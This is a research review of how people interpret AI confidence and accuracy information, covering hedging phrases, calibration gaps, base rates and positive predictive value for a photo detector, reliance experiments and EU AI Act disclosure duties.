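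Giving probability words fixed definitions does not ensure that people read them the same way in every context. For rain forecasts, the US National Weather Service defined "likely" as 60% or 70% and "chance" as 30% to 50%. But weather forecasters did not keep to these definitions when researchers gave them sentences on other subjects. On average, they read "chance" as 39% when it referred to a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and as 18% when it referred to life-threatening effects of a flu shot. They were apparently adjusting their reading of the word to how common they thought the event was.

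The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has the same problem with a much larger audience. Its reports use "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested such phrases in 24 countries and 17 languages. Most readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to a summary from Fordham University. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. For the most extreme words, it doubled the share of readings that matched the IPCC's definition, but that share had been small, so many readers still had the wrong number. In a proposal for an IPCC meeting in Oslo (IPCC, 2016), Budescu suggested also printing a narrower range where the data allowed it, such as "Likely (65%-75%)".

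Chatbots usually don't define the hedges they use. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, recorded how often people relied on trivia answers that opened with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". Few writers would expect such a large gap between the last two. However, the rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, and the answers did not come from a real model.

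### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well readers can judge from real model output whether an answer is right. Their study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and announced by UC Irvine (2025), had 301 participants in the United States.

The researchers first measured each model's internal confidence. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and the researchers took their confidence from the token probabilities of the answer letters. For short trivia answers, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. It answered each question, then received the question and its answer again and judged the answer true or false. Its confidence was the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

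Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but no confidence figure, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the model's default style. The calibration gap is the difference between the participants' calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs.

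| Model and questions | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of readers' confidence | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

Chance is 0.5, so the readers did only slightly better than guessing, while the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The readers' calibration error was also much higher than the model's in all three cases, and was about 0.29 for GPT-3.5. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from readers believing the model too often. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than those who didn't.

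The size of the calibration gap depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence evenly, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Readers who expected a chatbot to do better would look overconfident on these questions even if they judged everyday answers well.

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some explanations were long, some were short, and some were only the opening statement. For all three models, readers' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with length, but the extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Across the three models, the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the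 opening statement alone.

In the results so far, the wording did not depend on how confident the model was. To simulate wording that did, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. Both gaps then narrowed for all three models, though readers were generally still less well calibrated than the model. No participant used a system whose wording was reliable throughout. People who did might learn to trust its phrases, which might narrow the gaps further.

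Judging the model's accuracy better did not help participants answer more questions correctly. After rating each of the model's multiple-choice answers, participants chose their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful when people can look up the answer instead of having to guess again.

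Steyvers and colleagues offer two untested ideas about why a model with fairly accurate internal confidence writes such assured explanations. Developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Also, once a model has given its answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

All three models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human readers and models from 2026. The closest follow-up, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), tested models but not readers. Across 30 models, the confidence a model reported was only weakly related to its internal confidence on the same item. The two matched better on easier items and in stronger base models. Instruction-tuned models often reported higher confidence and were worse calibrated. The mismatch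 therefore persists in newer models, but how much it misleads today's readers is unknown.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, compared first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") with impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). In their experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three groups also saw AI answers, half of them wrong, that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in July 2023. For two of these groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was first-person for one group and impersonal for the other. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

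| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. This is weak evidence that "I" is what makes a hedge work, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within the groups, impersonal hedges lowered agreement by 13.8 percentage points and first-person hedges by only 6.1. The clearest difference was in willingness to use the system again, which was lower with first-person hedges.

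The group without AI did best, largely because the AI was wrong half the time and led people to search less. People without AI used their own internet searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged AI answers.

### Marking the whole answer or its parts

An answer can contain both a well-known fact and a shaky inference, and a single hedge at the start doesn't show which is uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more specific information about uncertainty helps. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw plain answers, and a second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw words shaded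 red, with darker shades where the model had given the word a lower probability. The study tested scores and colours, so its results may not carry over to hedging phrases.

The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it opened the answer's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw plain answers. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34%. The paper elsewhere gives lower click rates for the diagram group, so the direction of this effect is more certain than its size. People who saw the diagram were also less confident in their final answers. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

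Word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% without significantly changing how much people checked. A single score for the whole answer changed neither, but it lowered people's confidence in their final answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without leaving the page. If so, it didn't help them judge well, because they checked less and were no more accurate. The diagram also gave them arguments that the other groups did not see in that form, and each level of detail used a different display and a different method of estimating uncertainty. Any of these could have produced the differences. The experiment does show that more detailed warnings do not always make people more careful.

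### Does a hedge lower trust in right answers too?

Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8% with first-person hedges in the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) wrongly reports that hedging did not improve accuracy there. It cites the experiment to support the common objection that hedging makes people accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the objection is that hedging moves the reader's criterion and leaves d′ unchanged.

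An exploratory analysis by Kim, Liao and colleagues separates the two kinds of answer:

| | Right answers accepted, without and with a hedge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 56.4% → 48.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% → 83.1% | 67.2% → 52.0% |

Acceptance fell for both right and wrong answers, but more for wrong ones. The hedges were random, so people couldn't have used them to identify wrong answers. More likely, the hedges led people to check. In the first-person group, people searched the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, and a search is more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one.

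Whether hedging improves accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and hedges at random. Based on the experiment's figures, an impersonal hedge would lower people's accuracy by 11.7 points on nine answers in ten and raise it by 15.2 on the tenth, a net loss of about 9 points. A first-person hedge would produce a net loss of about 2 points. Hedging helped in the experiment partly because the AI was wrong so often.

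Poelitz and colleagues directly tested whether it matters which answers the AI hedges. Their 210 participants judged recorded moves from a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, tries to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person usually can't see which piece the AI has chosen. Participants took the describer's place and decided whether to accept each move or step in. Only 36% of the moves were right.

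| What the AI's message contained | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Original text and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half the wrong moves and no right ones | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% |

With the original text, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A plain description of the piece helped a good deal, even without hedging. Adding hedges to wrong moves made people accept them even less often and had little effect on how often they accepted right moves. This is strong evidence against the objection in its general form. But the researchers could place those hedges only because they knew the correct answers.

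The objection holds for the last row, which is closer to what a real system could do. The researchers asked the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the probability was spread over many pieces. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong moves, which is hardly better than random placement, since 64% of all moves were wrong. When a hedge fell on a right move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

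The model's own uncertainty had an AUC of 0.5 on these moves, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. This probably explains much of why matching words to internal confidence helped in one study and not in the other. A developer would therefore need to measure the AUC on the system's actual task before adding hedges. Hedging some messages may also make people more likely to accept errors in the others. In the puzzle experiment, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves that the model-based hedges had missed, against 56% of the same moves when no message contained a hedge. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but it is consistent with people taking the absence of a warning as reassurance.

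## Presenting a model's test results

A test result describes a model's record on many past cases, whereas a hedge or a confidence score describes one answer. Decision makers often see the result as a single figure, such as "95% accurate". Developers get this figure by running the model on cases that they kept out of its training and whose true answers they know. The figure is a good guide to the model's accuracy on new cases only if they resemble the test cases and contain a similar share of synthetic photos. Even then, people can't tell from it whether the model will be wrong on the next case.

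### What 95% means for 10,000 photos

Suppose a detector flags 95% of synthetic photos and 5% of real ones. An insurer receives 10,000 photos, of which 100 are synthetic.

| | Synthetic photos | Real photos | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are right, so the positive predictive value is 16%. A reviewer who took "95%" to be the chance that a flagged photo is synthetic would overestimate that chance by a factor of six. False alarms outnumber correct flags because 5% of the 9,900 real photos is 495, while 95% of the 100 synthetic photos is only 95.

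Plain accuracy is just as misleading here. The detector labels 95% of the photos correctly, but someone who called every photo real would label 99% correctly and never catch a synthetic one.

The flag is still very informative. It multiplies the odds that a photo is synthetic by the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, or 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Here the odds start at 1 to 99 and become 19 to 99, which is the same 16%. For an unflagged photo the ratio is 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19, and the chance that it is synthetic falls to about 1 in 1,900.

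When synthetic photos become more or less common, the positive predictive value changes a great deal, but the likelihood ratio stays the same as long as the kinds of photos don't change.

| Synthetic photos among 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 500 | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

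Developers often test on equal numbers of real and synthetic images, as in the last row. The 95% in that row would not hold at a claims desk where synthetic photos are rare. An insurer that doesn't know its base rate could thoroughly investigate a random sample of flagged photos and count how many are synthetic.

### Natural frequencies

The counts in this example are natural frequencies, which start from one group of cases and divide it up, so the base rate remains visible. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave people problems like this, such as working out the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram. People reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problem used probabilities and in 46% when it used natural frequencies. Natural frequencies require less arithmetic, since the reader only has to divide 95 by 95 + 495.

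A later meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined results from 35 articles and found much lower success rates, about 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies help, but about three quarters of people still get the answer wrong when given them. A designer who knows the base rate would do better to show the result directly, for example "of every 100 photos flagged here, about 16 are synthetic".

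### Confusion matrices, ROC curves and net benefit

The first table above is a confusion matrix, which sorts cases by the model's answer and by the truth. Specialists label its four cells true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) found that 98% of the 102 people surveyed had trouble with these terms. One asked whether "true" meant "positive positive".

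The researchers then gave 483 people the results of an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Each participant saw the results in one format and answered 11 questions about two groups of defendants.

| Format | Questions right, of 11 | Rated ease of understanding, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 6.65 | 2.9 |
| Matrix with plain labels, such as "labelled high risk" and "re-offended" | 8.2 | 5.1 |
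| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.9 | 4.8 |

Plain labels made the largest difference. Of the three charts, only the flow chart did significantly better overall than the plainly labelled matrix. Shen and colleagues suggest that its arrows show which way to read the data. People didn't find the flow chart any easier to understand, perhaps because it was unfamiliar.

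The plain labels mainly helped people find a count in the table and predict how the algorithm would label a new defendant whose later behaviour was already known. They did not significantly improve scores on the four questions that asked people to compare groups or work out a percentage. Those four included the only one of the 11 questions about how often a "high risk" label was wrong, which is what someone with a flagged case needs to know. The study is therefore good evidence for plain labels, but weaker evidence that they help people judge whether a "high risk" label is right.

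A confusion matrix shows the results at one cut-off. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the detector tells synthetic photos from real ones. If the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a hit rate of 95% with a false-alarm rate of 5% corresponds to an AUC of 0.99. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it can be close to 1, the maximum, even when most flags are wrong, as in the example, where five out of six are.

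The curve is more useful than its area because it shows what a different cut-off would do. A stricter cut-off on the same curve might flag only 0.5% of real photos and still catch about 76% of synthetic ones. The insurer would get 76 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so 60% of flags would be right, but it would miss 24 synthetic photos instead of 5. Reading such a curve takes some training. Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues designed a simplified bar chart for people outside machine learning because they think specialist charts rely on concepts too unfamiliar to show these readers what errors mean in practice.

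Neither the matrix nor the curve shows whether the detector is worth using, which depends on the cost of each kind of error. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin proposed for medical models in 2006, includes that cost:

net benefit = (true alarms / N) − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of cases, and t is the lowest probability at which the decision maker would want to act. An insurer that would investigate any photo with at least a 10% chance of being synthetic accepts nine needless investigations for each synthetic photo it catches, so each false alarm cancels one ninth of the benefit of a true alarm. The detector's net benefit is (95 − 495/9) / 10,000, or 0.004, as good as catching 40 synthetic photos with no false alarms. If the insurer would act only at 20%, each false alarm cancels a quarter of the benefit of a true alarm. Net benefit is then about −0.003, and the insurer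 would do better to ignore the flags. Net benefit changes from positive to negative when t passes 16%, the detector's positive predictive value.

### When people find accuracy acceptable

Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, measured how people weigh misses against false alarms. Their survey used counts to describe the accuracy of an imaginary system. For example, the system recognised 8 of 10 uses of a clothes dryer and reported 2 uses that never happened. People rated how acceptable they would find this accuracy. By varying the counts, the researchers could estimate how much weight people gave to precision (also called positive predictive value) and recall (also called the hit rate).

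The same 24 people rated two versions of a burglar alarm. Their ratings put 42% of the weight on precision when the alarm texted the owner and 53% when it called the police, because a false alarm was then a greater nuisance. Likewise, the detector in the photo example could be acceptable if a flag led to a request for another picture but unacceptable if it led to a rejected claim.

Ratings of imaginary systems are only a rough guide to how people judge real ones. Kay and colleagues asked 22 people in Seattle about weather apps they used. Predictions based on ratings of imaginary systems came within 0.93 points of these people's ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.09 for guessing the middle rating every time. People were also more lenient towards apps they used and less sensitive to differences in accuracy.

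Two systems with equal accuracy can also make different mistakes. In *More Than Accuracy*, Heuer and Breiter (2020) interviewed people with a background in machine learning about systems that recognise objects in images. The interviewees judged plausible errors less severe and preferred to see the probability of each prediction. Showing a few typical errors beside the accuracy figure might therefore help, though plausible errors can do just as much harm. For example, a false alarm on a heavily edited photo may be easy to understand, but it still puts an honest customer under suspicion.

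### Small tests, subgroups and new kinds of data

A test uses a limited number of cases, and another sample would give a somewhat different result. If a model gets 90 out of 100 test cases right, a 95% interval for its accuracy on cases of that kind runs from about 83% to 94%. With 900 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 88% and 92%.

Even a small error in the false-alarm rate matters when synthetic photos are rare. Suppose the detector's 5% false-alarm rate comes from a test on only 100 real photos, of which it flagged five. The interval for that rate is then about 2% to 11%. At the insurer, where 100 of 10,000 photos are synthetic, the share of flagged photos that are synthetic could be from about 8% to 30%.

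*Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) proposes showing the whole spread of values a measure could plausibly take, given the counts in the confusion matrix. It points out that different measures can rank the same models differently, and that developers often have a financial and reputational stake in those rankings. A buyer comparing two detectors therefore needs to know whether the gap between their scores is larger than chance would produce.

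An overall figure can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 80% of real photos come from newer phones, and the detector wrongly flags 3% of them. The other 20% come from older phones, and it wrongly flags 13% of those. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, but 257 of the 495 false alarms fall on the fifth of honest customers who have older phones. Measuring each group's rate reliably takes a large test, because a sample of 100 real photos would contain only about 20 from older phones.

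A large test doesn't help if the detector is then used on different kinds of cases. If fraudsters switched to a new image generator and the detector's hit rate fell from 95% to 40%, the insurer would get 40 true alarms and the same 495 false ones. Total alarms would fall only from 590 to 535, so staff might not notice that the detector was now missing most synthetic photos. To find out, the insurer would have to test the detector regularly on fresh photos of known origin, including some from new generators.

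### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Decision makers can compare a model's stated accuracy with the accuracy they observe when using it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied how people combine the two in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. Participants read about real speed dates. For each date, they predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. After 20 dates, they learned how accurate they and the model had been, and then they judged 20 more.

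In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same predictions, but some heard that the model's accuracy in earlier tests was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others heard no figure. People who heard 90% or 95% followed the model more often than the rest, but stated accuracy explained only about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. That fell to about 1.4% after they learned that the model was right on 16 of the first 20 dates. A bonus for correct answers made no significant difference.

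A second experiment with 757 people compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. Stated accuracy still had an effect after people saw the model get all 20 dates right, but it had no detectable effect after they saw it get only 11 right. A third experiment with 1,042 people compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%. Stated accuracy had an effect regardless of the accuracy people had observed, and observed accuracy also had an effect.

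Much of this behaviour looks sensible given sampling error. A result of 16 out of 20 is compatible with an accuracy of about 58% to 92%, so it gives little reason to reject a claim of 90%. A result of 11 out of 20 is compatible with about 34% to 74%, which is strong evidence against 90%. Yin and colleagues had based their stated figures on 500 test cases, so people who kept some faith in those figures were relying on the larger sample. A reviewer who seldom learns whether a photo was real has only the stated figure to judge the model by.

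People may also compare the model with themselves. An exploratory analysis by Yin and colleagues suggests that people trusted the model more after learning that it had outperformed them, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

Stating a model's accuracy can raise trust in it even when the accuracy is poor. In a deception-detection task, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that people trusted a model more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing. Explaining the 50% as a frequency almost removed this effect, so people may have taken any accuracy figure as a good sign until they understood what it meant. The effect didn't appear in the speed-dating results, where people told 60% or 70% followed the model about as often as those told nothing.

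He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that comparing an AI's accuracy to something familiar did not make people better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In their first study, 281 people decided on ten loan applications with advice from an AI. Some saw that the system was 75% accurate, and some also read that this was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against Covid. Such analogies might help people who don't understand percentages, but they made no difference even among people less comfortable with numbers. A second study with 248 people, each of whom saw several analogies, gave the same result.

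He and colleagues suspect that people followed the AI too little because they overestimated their own skill. In a pilot study, 20 people working without advice got only 43% of the decisions right. Participants in the main experiment did not get the kind of feedback on their own accuracy that the speed-dating participants received, and such feedback might help more than an analogy. The stated figure also described the task poorly, because the researchers had deliberately included four cases that their underlying model got wrong. A system that followed this model would have been right on six of the ten applications.

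### Choosing between systems by their accuracy

Buyers often have to choose an AI system before they can try it on their own cases, and a poor system may still have a good test score. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market with 330 people, who judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, ten of each. For each case, they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, and they earned money for each right answer.

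Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones, which the researchers call lemons, 15% of the time. (One passage of the paper says the lemons were wrong 15% of the time, but the payoffs only make sense if they were right 15% of the time.) Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label of about 65% or 90%. Every good system had the high label, but so did a third of the lemons, much as some products do well on a benchmark and fail in use. Only a low label therefore identified a lemon with certainty.

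The researchers compared people's choices with those of a rational Bayesian, who uses the label to update the chance that a system is good. When six of the ten systems are lemons, all four good systems and two of the lemons have the high label, so a high label raises the chance that a system is good from 40% to 67%. The researchers assumed that people would be right 55% of the time on their own, so a rational person would hand a decision to the chosen system only if it was likely to do better.

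| Lemons among the ten systems | Expected accuracy, choosing blindly | Expected accuracy, choosing a high label | Lemons chosen without labels | Lemons chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 32.1% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 92.2% | 84.5% |

The last two columns show the share of handed-over decisions that went to a lemon. Labels reduced this share in all three markets, and people earned significantly more with labels in the first two. With six lemons, labels made handing over a decision better than deciding alone.

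Erlei and colleagues describe the shares of lemons chosen, 34.6% with six lemons and 84.5% with nine, as about 15 and 55 percentage points too high. That seems to underrate people's ability to choose a system, because someone who picked at random among the high labels would still get a lemon a third of the time with six lemons and three quarters of the time with nine. People came close to the first figure, but their 84.5% with nine lemons was nearer to the 90% expected from ignoring the labels than to 75%.

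Participants made a larger mistake in deciding when to use a system. With nine lemons, a rational person who saw only the accuracy labels would have decided every case alone, but participants with and without labels still handed over about a third of their decisions. With three lemons, they handed over only about 60%, though the systems were likely to help. Labels did not significantly change how often people used the systems.

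Another 30 people were offered nine lemons and one good system, but they also saw a label for data quality that identified the good one with certainty. The extra label helped them earn far more than people who saw only the accuracy labels. Yet they handed over just 57.7% of their decisions, and many preferred their own judgement to a system that was right 90% of the time and clearly better than they were.

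### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Developers must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. Where appropriate, they must include the system's performance for specific groups of people and relevant information about the test data.

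These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

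The Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that help police evaluate the reliability of evidence, but not detectors that check photos in phone insurance claims. Even for listed uses, the two articles don't prescribe a particular measure or require developers to state a positive predictive value. Developers could not calculate that value without knowing each customer's base rate. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, which would have to work out what the figures mean for its own cases and tell its reviewers.

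Erlei and colleagues argue that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than detailed reporting. Their experiment supports simple labels where most systems are good or the market is mixed. But where most systems were poor, the accuracy label alone did not significantly raise earnings, while adding the data-quality label raised them substantially.

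## Why a clear confidence score may not improve the decision

A confidence score can be well calibrated and easy to read without improving decisions. To benefit from it, people have to notice the score, believe it, compare it with their own view of the case and choose an answer. They can go wrong at any of these steps.

### When people and the model make the same mistakes

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing people a model's confidence did not improve their decisions. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more. For each case, workers gave their own answer and then decided whether to use the model's instead. Only half of them could see the model's answer when they decided. Half also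 saw the model's confidence, stated as the number of times out of ten that it was right on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate. Workers earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

People who saw the scores used the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see them relied on it about equally at every level of confidence. However, showing the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers.

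In the experiment, people working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and both did worse on the same cases. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers. When its confidence was low, people were no more accurate than the model, so relying on their own judgement didn't help. But each of the eight versions of the experiment had only nine participants, so it could have missed a small improvement.

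Zhang and colleagues also told half the participants that the model had no data on people's marital status, which the participants could see. This made no difference either, but including marital status raised the model's accuracy only from 83% to 84%.

Complementarity means that a person and a model do better together than either does alone. It requires them to make different mistakes. Suppose a detector classifies ten phone photos, gets photos 9 and 10 wrong, and gives low confidence scores only to those two. A reviewer follows the detector on the first eight and decides the last two alone.

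| Photos the reviewer would get wrong alone | Reviewer alone | Detector alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9 and 10 | 7 right | 8 right | 8 right |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 7 right | 8 right | 10 right |

The detector's confidence is equally informative in both rows, and the reviewer uses it in the same way. If a detector is right on 55% of its low-confidence photos, overruling it on those photos improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right on more than 55% of them. The reviewer's accuracy on all photos isn't enough to determine whether they meet that threshold.

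On many tasks, there may be little to gain from choosing between a person's answer and an AI's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about facts, long documents and deception. Excluding one set of questions that was very easy for the model, the model got 68.9% right, while the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect choice between them would have reached only about 78%. Choosing by confidence reached 69.3%, because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

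### Human-AI teams and the better of the two alone

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They reported differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

| Person with AI, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
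| The better of the two, where the person was better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

AI help usually improved people's performance, but when the AI was stronger than the person, using it alone would have been better. This loss occurred mainly in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (average effect −0.27). For tasks such as writing, the average effect was positive but not significantly different from zero. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages poorly predict the result for any particular system.

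One research team tested people on two tasks, using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI alone. On bird photos, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. The bird result could also mean that people and the AI made mistakes on different birds, which overall accuracy figures can't show.

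Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

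### Overlooking or rejecting the score

People may pay little attention to a confidence score even when they can see it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players in 24 matches. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. When teams revised their answers, they cited agreement with or between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0% and confidence scores in 2.2%. Players may have used the scores without mentioning them. Ignoring them was reasonable, because the AIs came from different developers, so one system's 90% could mean something different from another's, and decisions based on confidence were right only 52.3% of the time.

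People may also notice a score and refuse to follow it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each person read ten accounts, half of them lies, along with verdicts from a supposed AI lie detector. The researchers invented the verdicts, making the detector right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and told each group how accurate its detector was. Both the detector and the participants answered on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true).

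With the better detector, participants' answers had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector's own verdicts. Participants would have done much better by copying the detector. With the poor detector, they did about as well as the detector did. (The paper's discussion mistakenly calls both AUCs accuracies.)

Participants mainly resisted accusations of lying. When the better detector called an account a lie, their answers were on average 17 points closer to "true" than its verdict, but when it called an account true, their answers were only 3 points closer to "lie". Their answers differed more from the detector's verdict when its accusation was more confident.

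Part of that last result comes from the scale, because a verdict near the end leaves people more room to move back towards the middle. The same should apply to confident verdicts of "true", but how far people departed from those did not change significantly with confidence. People who tend to believe what they read and give the detector too little weight could produce this pattern, so it isn't clear that high confidence itself put them off. The researchers also assigned confidence at random, so a high-confidence verdict was right no more often than a low-confidence one. People might respond differently to confidence that tracks accuracy.

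Loconte and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation has negative social consequences. They also found that participants who thought they were better than the detector gave answers that differed more from its verdicts.

### Weighing advice against one's own view

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers often record a person's answer before and after the advice. The informative cases are those in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

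| Who was right at first | The person keeps their answer | The person switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| The AI | Under-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

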